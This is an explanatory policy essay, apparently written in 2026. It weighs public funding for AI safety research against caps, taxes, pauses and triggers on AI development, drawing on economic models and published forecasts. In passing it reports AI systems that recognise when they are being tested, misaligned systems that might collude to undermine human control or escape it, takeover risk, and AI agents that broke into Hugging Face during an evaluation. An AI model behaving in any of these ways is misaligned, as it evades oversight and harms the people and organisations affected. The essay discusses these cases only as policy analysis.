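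This is a good reason to take the early forecasts seriously, but most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that no group's forecasts are especially reliable. Governments therefore need policies that work tolerably well whether they have one year or twenty-five.

### How long each policy takes

A doctoral student who starts on a government grant in 2027 will probably finish after 2030. That is too late if AI research is fully automated in 2027, but if AGI arrives in 2050, the student will have had about two decades to work on safety. Grants for compute, or for people who already have the skills, can produce results sooner.

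Safety research can also come too early. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that researchers who experiment on the wrong kind of AI system may learn little about the one that turns out to be dangerous. As that system gets closer to being built, they can be more confident about which techniques it will use.

A limit can slow development as soon as it takes effect, but passing the law and setting up inspections takes time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022 as a precedent for such delays. Four years later, there is still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

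Starting limits too early also has a drawback, because a country that limits only its own companies uses up its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have no new American models and methods to copy. A fixed cap on research compute also adds most of its delay while AI is relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

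Some people who want to prepare for a slowdown are glad that it did not happen sooner. The essay *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* argues that AI development from 2022 to 2025 brought large benefits and useful experience with the systems that researchers must learn to align. Amodei takes a similar view of the 2023 pause proposal. The essay adds that the right time to pause is getting close.

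### Time or researchers?

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, an essay that uses spending figures from late 2024, offers a simple way to compare the policies. If T is the time left before superintelligent AI and N is the number of trained safety researchers, progress on safety is roughly

P = q × T × √N,

where q is how productive the research is at the current level of AI. Doubling the time doubles progress, while doubling the number of researchers multiplies it by only 1.4. Doubling both multiplies progress by 2.8, and matching that without extra time would take eight times as many researchers.

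The essay calls the square root a "very rough estimate". It reflects the idea that more people help, but some work takes time however many people do it. If the exponent is a instead of one half, the number of researchers has to grow by a factor of 2^(1 + 1/a) to match a doubling of both.

| Exponent | Progress with twice the researchers | Progress with twice the time and researchers | Researchers needed to match this without extra time |
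|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 3.4 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times |

The essay assumes that doubling the available time might also double the number of researchers, because new people can train during the delay. This slightly overstates the benefit, since the newcomers are not there from the start. If the field doubles every three years, extending three years to six multiplies total progress by 2.4.

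The essay put safety spending at up to $0.2 billion a year, so an eightfold increase would have brought it to at most $1.6 billion. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, foundations alone expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, and an eightfold increase from there would bring the total to $14.4 billion. But if the extra money mostly raises researchers' salaries, the number of researchers will grow less than eightfold.

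Delay costs more than grants, though the amount is very uncertain. The essay's guess was that doubling the time might mean a ten-year delay and cost the leading companies $5 trillion. There is no comparable estimate for 2026, but according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. If a delay cost them half of that, they would lose $50 billion a year, about four times the additional $12.6 billion in grants.

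The comparison depends heavily on how much time is left. In the model, one extra year adds the same amount of progress whenever dangerous AI is due, but matching that progress by adding researchers takes a much larger increase in their number when time is short. The table assumes the number of researchers rises in proportion to the $1.8 billion budget.

| Time left | Researchers needed to match one extra year | Additional grants per year | Additional grants in total |
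|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times as many | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 3 years | 1.8 times | $1.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 10 years | 1.2 times | $0.4 billion | $3.8 billion |

The total cost hardly changes with the timeline, but no field can train four times as many experts in a few months. If dangerous AI is ten years away, hiring a fifth more researchers is an ordinary target. Short timelines therefore favour a limit and long ones favour grants, unless AI systems can do enough safety research to make up for the shortage of researchers.

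The model doesn't estimate how much danger the progress removes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the reduction in risk from AI at about one percentage point per year of alignment research, a guess that assumes a 50 per cent risk in 2022 and about 50 years of work to remove it. If the problem is that hard, neither a one-year delay nor a few billion dollars comes close to solving it.

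### Short races and long races

Timing also affects whether a safety rule helps. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race between careful and careless developers, using the baseline model from the previous section. Developers need W steps to reach a prize B, and at each step they share an income b from the products they already have. The prize matters most to developers in a short race, where B/W is much larger than b, while current income matters more in a long race, where B/W is much smaller than b.

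In the table, a regulator has a one in two chance of catching a careless developer at each step, and a developer who is caught loses that step's income. The table uses the paper's example values: a prize of 10,000, an income of 4 per step, precautions that cost 1, and careless developers who move 1.5 times as fast. The gains are each developer's average per step.

| Race | Risk of disaster | Gain if both are careful | Gain if both are careless | What developers tend to choose |
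|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 60% | 51 | 31 | Carelessness |
| 100 steps | 20% | 51 | 61 | Carelessness |
| 1 million steps | 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 | Precautions |
| 1 million steps | 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 | Precautions |

At a 60 per cent risk, developers in a long race take precautions anyway, but those in a short race need a rule to make them do so. At a 20 per cent risk, such a rule makes developers in a short race worse off. In a long race, the harm comes from the inspections, because without them developers would skip the precautions and gain 1.6 each.

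Han and colleagues conclude that controlling speed matters most in a short race and monitoring in a long one. A government that expects a long race might therefore rely on inspections and fines, but these will barely work if the race turns out to be short, because the prize for winning outweighs any lost income. The government needs to know only whether the race is short or long, not exactly when dangerous AI will arrive.

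It is hard to tell even whether the AI race is short or long. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, according to Todd. Suppose it expects to win a prize worth $1 trillion. If the prize is two years away, it is worth $500 billion for each year of work, far more than the company's current income. If it is 24 years away, it is worth only $42 billion a year, less than its current income. Whether the company is in a short race or closer to a long one therefore depends on the forecast.

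Like the baseline model, the table leaves out harm to outsiders. Counting that harm could justify precautions at a 20 per cent risk in both races.

### Fund early and limit late

Since researchers take years to train and a delay is most valuable when dangerous AI is close, a government could pay for safety research now and wait to limit the pace of AI development. If dangerous AI turns out to be decades away, the public will have paid for some research before it was needed, but nobody will have given up the benefits of AI.

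A limit planned for later may never take effect. The AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing at roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. But it warns that the government might change its mind before then. Companies might also pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have reached this one.

A limit planned for late in AI development may also be needed sooner than expected. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would take effect in July 2028, after the year in which the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher. Someone who believes that forecast cannot safely postpone the limit.

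### Prepare the tools without using them

A government can put a limit in place faster if it builds the tools before deciding to impose one. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. IFP proposes 23 preparatory measures, chosen to cost little or bring other benefits even if automated AI research proves harmless. They include test sites for hardware that verifies how companies use their chips, and a data centre that outsiders can fully inspect.

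IFP also wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. That is very cheap by the standard used earlier for a safety programme. At $10 million per life, a year's budget is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 40 million.

*the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* recommends that today's verification specialists work on methods officials could use immediately, such as inspection procedures and satellite monitoring. It expects the decision about the pace of AI development to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days and involved about 15 main decision-makers, whereas the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. Fewer than 100 people work full time on verifying what frontier AI developers do. The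 essay says it would not be surprising if that number grew 100 to 1,000 times after an interim deal had provided more time, so more elaborate hardware can wait for the larger workforce.

But preparation alone does not slow AI development. Officials can keep improving their tools while companies pass one dangerous milestone after another, and a well-funded programme may make it easier to put off the decision. Tools that nobody has used may also fail when needed. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would rather try out a real minimum of 5 to 20 per cent of compute for safety research than only practise measuring that share.

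### Set a trigger

Lawmakers could decide in advance by passing a law that starts the limit automatically when AI reaches a measured level of capability. This is attractive when people disagree about timing, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 can accept a trigger that Kokotajlo expects to matter next year. Each expects the limit to start at the right time. IFP hopes that specific thresholds will make such compromises possible.

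The threshold has to be low enough to leave time to act, and how low depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose officials need six months to confirm a result and put the limit into force. They must then set the threshold 7 points below the dangerous level if capability rises 14 points a year, and 21 points below if it rises 42. A government that prepares for the faster case and gets the slower one will impose its limit a year too early.

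Even experts can misjudge how soon AI will cross a threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

A trigger is also useless if the warning comes too late. In Asterisk's conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, assumes there would be a clear sign in time. The other participant is less sure that society could respond, since powerful misaligned systems might work together to undermine human control. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that no single laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Gradual change would give governments more time, but it would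 also make any threshold easier to dispute.

Ambiguous test results are probably the most serious problem, because companies will stand to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on how officials interpret them. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) makes a similar point about companies that promise to pause if their rivals do. They would have to act on uncertain evidence about those rivals, which companies rarely do. An automatic legal trigger would be more dependable than a promise, but only if the law left little room to argue about the test.

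### Limit development now

The remaining option is to accept that the limit may come too early, since a government can lift an unnecessary limit but can't undo a catastrophe. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She also thinks people would restart AI development if they stopped it. She compares the worry that they wouldn't to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

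How likely an early arrival has to be depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the chance that dangerous AI arrives soon, acting now is the better bet when

cost of a late limit / cost of an early limit > (1 − p)/p.

Limiting AI development now is justified at Kokotajlo's probability of 50 per cent if a late limit would be worse than an early one, and at Erdil's 20 per cent if it would be more than four times as bad. Anyone who thinks a late limit could mean human extinction will probably consider both conditions met, so the two forecasts could lead to the same policy. Erdil nevertheless thinks it is too early to pause.

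Some critics deny that an early limit is easy to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, forum user wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, and that a pause could frighten them away and leave only slow improvements in computer chips to drive progress. This is a reasonable worry about a pause of unknown length. It applies less to a cap on research, because companies could keep selling existing models and would still have a reason to buy chips.

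A more serious objection is that a country can use up its technological lead only once. If the United States slowed down for a year in 2027 and dangerous systems did not arrive until 2035, China might have caught up long before the delay could do much good. The AI Futures Project replies that American companies are too easy to steal from. If they race ahead now, China could steal very capable models, while a slowdown would give them time to improve their security and might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. In August, the group's members still disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately, although they all supported a moderate trial.

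## How should uncertainty about how harmful AI will be affect the choice?

Even if a government knew exactly when powerful AI would arrive, it wouldn't know how much harm the AI would do. Studying and using AI will reduce some of that uncertainty. The government therefore has to decide what to allow in the meantime and how much to spend on better evidence.

### What waiting is worth

Take an invented technology that people can use for two periods. With a probability of 80 per cent it is safe and earns 10 in each period. Otherwise it causes a loss of 60 that nobody can reverse. Adopting it at once is worth

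0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4.

If waiting for one period reveals whether the technology is safe, society gives up the first period's earnings but avoids the loss:

0.8 × 10 = 8.

The option value of waiting is the difference, which is also 4. If p is the probability of harm, b the earnings per period and L the loss, waiting is better when

pL > (1 − p)b.

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids (12 in the example), and the right side is the expected income it gives up (8).

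Safety research can reverse this result by making the loss smaller, so a successful programme of rewards can remove the reason for a limit. If research has already halved the loss to 30, adopting at once is worth 10, while waiting is still worth 8. Adopting at once is the better choice whenever the loss is below 40.

For waiting to be worthwhile, people also have to learn from it. If studies detect a dangerous technology with probability q, waiting is worth 8 − 12(1 − q), which is better than adopting at once only if q is above two-thirds. That standard is hard to meet for AI, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

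Sometimes people can learn how dangerous a technology is only by using it. They can start with a small trial, but its value depends heavily on how much it reveals and how much damage it can do.

| What society does in the first period | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopts the technology fully | 4 |
| Waits and learns whether it is safe | 8 |
| Waits and learns nothing | 0 |
| Runs a trial at one-tenth scale that reveals the truth | 7.6 |
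| Runs a trial at one-tenth scale with a one in ten chance of revealing a danger | 0.4 |
| Runs a trial at one-tenth scale that can cause the entire loss | −3.2 |

The informative trial earns 1 in the first period and 10 in the second if the technology is safe, and loses only 6 if it isn't. The uninformative trial is nearly worthless because seeing no harm lowers the probability of danger only from 20 to 18.4 per cent, and expanding would still not be worth the risk. In the last row, society takes the full risk in return for a tenth of the first period's income.

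### When time reveals the danger

The case for waiting to adopt a technology is strongest when evidence about its harms arrives whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the industries that use it cannot switch back.

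Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Let μ₀ be the initial probability that the technology is disastrous, and λ the yearly rate at which such a disaster would show itself. After t quiet years, the probability is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

In the paper's example, μ₀ is 20 per cent and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. The probability falls to 13 per cent after 10 years without a disaster, 8 per cent after 20 and 3 per cent after 40.

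An industry should switch to the new technology once the year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it if it proves harmful. At the start, the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves a given industry stuck with the technology is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent. The industries with the least to lose switch first, and adoption usually speeds up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent.

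Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because they assume that harm grows with the technology's abilities. In the most dangerous industry, the damage each year after a disaster is five times output, a net loss of four times output. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a permanent loss of that size equals 286 years of the industry's current output if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and 2,000 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. When the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

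The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative, and two assumptions make them long. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters would gain little even without the danger. The higher growth rate is also just below the discount rate, so distant damage counts very heavily. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain these values are.

A more basic problem is that the policy in their model limits where people use AI but not its development, and the technology improves at the same rate however many industries adopt it. This is an argument for keeping AI out of, say, schools or power grids until people know more, but a much weaker one for capping capability research. Keeping AI away from customers also would not help if the danger came from an AI system that a developer was using internally.

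### When only use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans changes one assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if people discover harm through real use, fast adoption can be right because it exposes problems sooner.

Gans uses the term "lab learning" for evidence that people can gather without releasing a product. Lab learning works well for drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how millions of people react. For example, researchers can test in a lab whether a chatbot marks essays accurately, but they can't easily find out whether students would lose their motivation or eventually learn more if everyone had one.

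In Gans's model, AI brings a benefit b in each period and may also cause damage d, with probability μ. The more of the economy adopts AI in the first period, the more likely it is that any damage becomes visible before the second. If people can stop using AI after a bad result, full adoption is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ discounts the second period. Suppose the benefit is 10, the damage is 30 and δ is 1. Without any chance to learn, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of damage is below 33 per cent. With learning, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. At a probability of 40 per cent, for example, society expects to lose 2 in the first period and gain 6 in the second, because it continues only if AI turns out to be harmless.

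If nobody can reverse adoption, the threshold in this example drops to about 38 per cent, and a society close to that level of doubt should start with half the economy or less. The next table compares the best speed of adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| What reveals the danger | If people can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
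|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for moderate pessimists |
| Time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The model also affects the case for rewarding safety work. Reducing the damage from AI makes it more attractive to adopt, but when adoption is reversible, it also makes early use less valuable as an experiment, because there is less harm to discover. Gans recommends also funding alternative AI designs that the market neglects. If the dominant design proves harmful, regulators can act much more easily when a workable replacement exists. Funding these alternatives keeps options open, as waiting does, but doesn't delay anyone.

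Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. After an AI takeover, people could not use what they had learned. Gans also assumes that damage is proportional to use, so small experiments do little harm. That is less certain for AI agents that act on their own. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation, not while serving customers.

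### A speed limit that officials can adjust

In practice, people learn about AI both by using it and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways and cannot undo what it has already scaled up. The company takes too many risks because it bears too little of the harm or gets too much of the benefit. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that a regulator cap how far the company may scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives.

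The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the company itself, using only the evidence it has. The company may go more slowly without a penalty. If the company has no private evidence, society gets the result the regulator planned. If it has private evidence of danger, it may hold back. Because the company is more willing than society to take risks, evidence alarming enough to make it stop would have made society stop too, so the result is at least as good as the regulator's plan.

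No other rule guarantees more, since the regulator can never be sure that the company knows anything extra. Of the rules with this guarantee, the adjustable cap is also the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway. A tax on progress below the cap might make the company stop even though AI was turning out well. In an earlier model, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the same economists did combine a tax on risky research with a fixed quota on experiments.

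The guarantee covers the worst that can happen because of the company's knowledge and preferences. It does not cover the worst that AI could do. The regulator needs no access to the company's private evidence, but it does need:

- a probability that the technology is dangerous, which the company shares at the outset
- an estimate of the benefits and harms at every scale
- an understanding of what evidence it will receive if it waits or allows more scaling
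- the power to enforce the cap completely

The company must also see all the evidence that the regulator sees. If the regulator puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 per cent when the evidence supports 30 per cent, it will set the cap far too high, and the company may go all the way up to it. The model has only one company, so it leaves out competition between companies.

The result still holds if safety research can turn a dangerous technology into a safe one, provided that doing so does not get easier as the technology grows. Waiting then gives the regulator time to learn more and researchers time to reduce the harm.

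In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the 2023 call for a six-month pause premature, because stronger AI systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them had taught people a great deal. The break-in at Hugging Face came a month later. The advantage of an adjustable limit is that officials who already had the power to change it could have left it loose in 2023 and tightened it after the break-in.

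### Prices or quantities?

A government can influence AI development by changing its price or by fixing its quantity. A tax on capability research makes faster development more expensive but lets companies decide how fast to go. A cap sets a maximum speed, regardless of the cost to companies. Policies for safety work differ in the same way, since a tax credit lowers its price, while requiring companies to devote a minimum share of compute to it fixes its quantity.

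The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in 1974. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) summarises his finding that fixing the quantity is better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits. For AI, the cost is the profit companies lose by slowing down, and the benefit is the harm avoided.

Suppose the regulator doesn't know exactly how profitable speed is. Let f be how quickly the profit from an extra point of capability falls as development speeds up, and h how quickly the harm from an extra point rises. If both change at a constant rate, a cap is better when

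h > f.

Suppose the ideal pace is 11 points a year if speed is very profitable and 9 if it isn't. A cap of 10 misses the ideal by 1 point either way. If h is three times f, a tax that is right on average leads companies to advance by 14 points if speed is very profitable and 6 if it isn't, so it misses by 3 points. If f is three times h, the tax misses by only a third of a point. The loss rises with the square of the error, so the loss under the tax is nine times the loss under the cap when h is three times f, and a ninth of it when f is three times h.

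Uncertainty about the overall level of harm doesn't favour either policy in this comparison, at least if it is unrelated to uncertainty about profits. The regulator has to set the tax or the cap before it knows how harmful AI will be, and either would be wrong by the same amount. The choice depends on how steeply the harm rises. Fraud and bad advice probably grow roughly in line with the use of AI, which favours taxes or liability. The danger of a takeover may stay low until AI can automate AI research and then rise very quickly, which favours a cap set safely below that point. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, or whether the rise would be so sudden.

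A tax that reflects severe harm can also be high enough to work as a ban. Acemoglu and Lensman's model can be applied to an industry in which a disaster would do yearly damage worth four times the industry's output, with half of it falling on outsiders. With their figures, the correct tax starts at about 71 per cent of the industry's output if AI improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and at 500 per cent if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Few companies would use AI at either rate.

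The correct tax also varies between industries. A single rate can't make the most dangerous industries wait longest to adopt AI if the companies in them bear little of the harm. Social media companies, for example, may profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries for a time and letting the other industries decide for themselves.

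### When developers disagree about the risk

Taxes have another weakness if developers are more optimistic than the public. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion but might cause $10 billion of harm. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20 per cent, so it expects $2 billion of harm and would block the release. The developer thinks the chance is 2 per cent. Even if the law makes it pay for all the harm, it expects to pay only $200 million, so it releases the model.

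Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging developers for the harm they actually cause works when the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but not when the developer is more optimistic. A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, would stop the release in this example. It works less well for deciding how many people should try a new system before its general release, because the correct tax for that trial depends on what the developer privately believes. Developers would pay less if they claimed to be worried, so they have a reason to pretend. Under a single tax rate, the most optimistic developers run trials that are too large, and others may run trials that are too small.

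Under the proposed alternative, the regulator either approves the system at once or sets a maximum size for a trial. After the trial, it allows a general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. This works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

The best size for a trial depends on how much a small one reveals. In the model, a trial with n users produces useful evidence with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to guarantee such evidence. If κ is 1 million and α is one half, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 per cent chance of producing evidence, and one with 250,000 has a 50 per cent chance. A lower α makes a small trial more likely to produce evidence.

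Financial regulators already use a similar system. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting companies test products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same. A newer version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. However, Anthropic restricted that release voluntarily.

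The proposal treats the regulator's view of the risk as the one that should count. If developers are more optimistic because they understand their systems better, the regulator will sometimes block a product that would have been safe.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), however, finds that rules that apply after harm occurs, especially liability, do better than advance restrictions in many cases. But liability only works if the developer can pay. If the developer in the example had only $4 billion, it would expect to pay $800 million even if it agreed that the chance of harm was 20 per cent, and it would still release the model. The two-step rule still works when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

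### What if safety research does not work?

How much limits and rewards achieve depends on how well safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Li Gan, who also built the model of three racing companies, works out what a government can promise without knowing this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

In the paper, a government wants to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and delay no advance by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot catch up. Developing AI at full speed through the dangerous period would take 18 months, so the government has at most 30 months. Without safety research, AI at the end of the dangerous period would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Even with every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research would take at least 17.2 months.

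That figure rests on a guess about how productive the research is. If its actual productivity is a times the guess, researchers need at least

17.2 / a months.

This is more than 30 months if a is below 0.57. A government that can't rule out such low productivity can't guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline, whatever rule it chooses.

Gan also describes a plan that keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops AI at its original pace. Its compute quadruples in that year, so it can keep to this pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even at the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. If the government could rule out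 any productivity below the original guess, customers would lose only 4.1 per cent under a different plan. Research that measures how well safety work reduces danger would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make any model safer itself.

If safety research makes less progress than expected, a ceiling on danger requires a longer delay, while fixed shares of compute keep development on schedule but let the danger rise. The table shows the longest delay to any advance.

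| Productivity of safety research, compared with the guess | Delay under a risk ceiling | Delay under fixed compute shares |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | 25 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 52 months | 12 months |

If safety research achieves nothing, some limits increase the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, fixed compute shares raise it by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that makes companies use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points. Both rules make development take longer, and half of the danger at full speed is state risk, which builds up over time. A grant for safety research that achieved nothing would not prolong this period of danger.

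A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even when the research is useless, because companies return with more chips and pass through the dangerous levels faster. Critics of a pause fear this same sudden jump. Gan counts it as a benefit by assuming that rushing an advance doesn't make it more dangerous. If it does, the benefit could disappear.

The choice also depends on whether research on today's models will protect people from later ones. If it does, an early pause is best, and a year spent partly on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If research instead becomes three times as productive on the strongest models and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best pause starts about nine months into the dangerous period and lowers the chance to 27 per cent.

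These results, like Gan's racing model, are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they are not evidence of how productive safety research is.

### Which mistake can people undo?

Supporters of limits argue that rushing ahead would be reckless because nobody knows how dangerous AI will become, while opponents argue against giving up the benefits when nobody has shown the danger to be large. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Joshua Gans's research, the usual argument for precaution is "turned on its head" when people can assess harm only in the real world.

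OpenAI's Sam Altman took a similar view in a 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote. He expected serious risks but thought the only proper way to address them was to "ship product and learn". By 2026, he was talking about the need for a slower pace.

People who expect some of AI's effects to be hard to reverse can still disagree about whether to pause development. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, accepts that some unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse, but he prefers small experiments to a pause because they could reveal harm while people can still limit the damage. Someone who fears that a single misaligned system could escape human control would reject that reasoning, because even a small experiment could then cause the full harm.

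Limits can be hard to reverse too. A rule may outlast its purpose, as the American ban on trials of strep A vaccines did, or a country may lose a technological lead that it can't regain. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a temporary limit has a probability r of becoming permanent. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − r), and adopting the technology at once is better if r is above 50 per cent.

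The size of the possible loss matters even more. If it is below 40, waiting isn't worthwhile even when the limit is certain to end on time. If it is above 80, even a permanent ban would be better than adopting the technology at once. Someone who thinks mainly of misinformation and lost jobs may put the possible loss from AI below 40, while someone who thinks of human extinction will put it far above 80.

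Between those figures, the answer depends on how likely the limit is to end on time. Rewards don't raise that question because an unnecessary reward mostly costs money, which is partly why Han and colleagues prefer rewards while the risk is unclear. But if the danger is severe and the safety research fails, the money saved by avoiding a limit would not make up for the harm.

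## Can the two policies be combined, and who would pay?

A government can both fund safety research and slow AI development, and several of the most detailed proposals from 2026 include some of each. How much a government gains by using both depends largely on how hard it is to make AI safe.

### How each policy helps the other

Delaying AI development by a year achieves little unless people use the time for safety research, and that research must produce a safety method before the dangerous system arrives for the method to help. Between these extremes, the benefit of combining the policies depends on how quickly research reduces the danger. Suppose each year of safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining danger. The table shows how much is left from a starting danger of 100.

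| Time and research | Hard problem: a year's work removes 10% | Easy problem: a year's work removes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One year at the present rate | 90 | 50 |
| One year at twice the rate | 81 | 25 |
| Two years at the present rate | 81 | 25 |
| Two years at twice the rate | 66 | 6 |

If the problem is hard, more research or more time alone lowers the danger by 9 points, while both together lower it by 24, more than the sum of the separate gains. If the problem is easy, each alone lowers it by 25 points but both together by only 44, because the first improvement leaves less danger for the second to remove. The combined gain falls below the sum once a year's work at the present rate removes more than about 38 per cent of the danger. Someone who thinks AI safety is very hard therefore has the most reason to want both policies, while someone who thinks researchers are close to solving it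 can choose whichever is cheaper.

Competition between developers strengthens the case for using both policies. In Gan's model of three racing companies, better safety research leads the companies to go faster, which cancels part of the benefit. A binding limit would prevent this speed-up. Safety research can also make a limit easier to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies are more willing to keep a slower pace when safety research progresses faster.

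### How they get in each other's way

Safety research and capability research use the same chips, but a limit on capability research doesn't automatically give the chips to safety researchers. In the example Larsen and Dean use to explain their cap, most of the freed compute goes to customers and only about 15 per cent to research unrelated to capabilities. The two policies also need some of the same people, because an auditor who can recognise capability research could probably do safety research instead.

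American legislative procedure makes rewards easier to pass than limits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Other bills often need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. A tax credit for safety research could pass through reconciliation, but a cap on capability research probably could not. If legislators proposed both together, they might pass only the credit and then treat it as their answer to AI risk.

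Companies could use voluntary commitments as an excuse in the same way. The White House accord of September 2026 sets aside no compute for safety research, as Gan notes, and doesn't specify who should give any up. But a company that opposes a limit can still cite it as evidence that the industry is already acting.

It is hard to know how often weak measures displace strong ones. California's SB 27 combines the two, as it would cap capability research and let a regulator require a minimum share of compute for safety. IFP worries more about having no careful plan. If AI causes serious harm, public pressure could lead to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres, which would also remove compute that could help solve other problems.

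### The parallel with climate policy

Climate policy is the best-studied case of combining a restriction with a reward. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use clean or dirty technology, such as solar or coal power. Researchers work on whichever is more profitable to improve. If dirty technology starts far enough ahead, it has the larger market, so researchers keep improving it until the environment collapses.

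A carbon tax corrects one market failure, which is that polluters do not pay for the harm they cause. A research subsidy corrects another, which is that inventors are not paid for the help they give to later inventors. The second failure matters more for clean technology because most of its market lies in the future.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, give a formula for how the two policies redirect research. If both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed and each improvement is small, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

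R = (1 + q)(1 + τ)^ε × (C/D)^(β(ε − 1)).

Here q is the subsidy rate, τ is the carbon tax rate, and C and D are the productivities of clean and dirty technology. ε measures how easily each technology can replace the other, and β is labour's share of production costs. Researchers switch to clean technology when R is above 1.

For example, if ε is 3, β is two-thirds and dirty technology is twice as productive as clean technology, either a carbon tax of 36 per cent or a subsidy of 152 per cent would redirect research alone. A 15 per cent tax combined with a 66 per cent subsidy would also be enough. If the government waited until dirty technology was four times as productive, it would need a tax of 85 per cent or a subsidy of 535 per cent.

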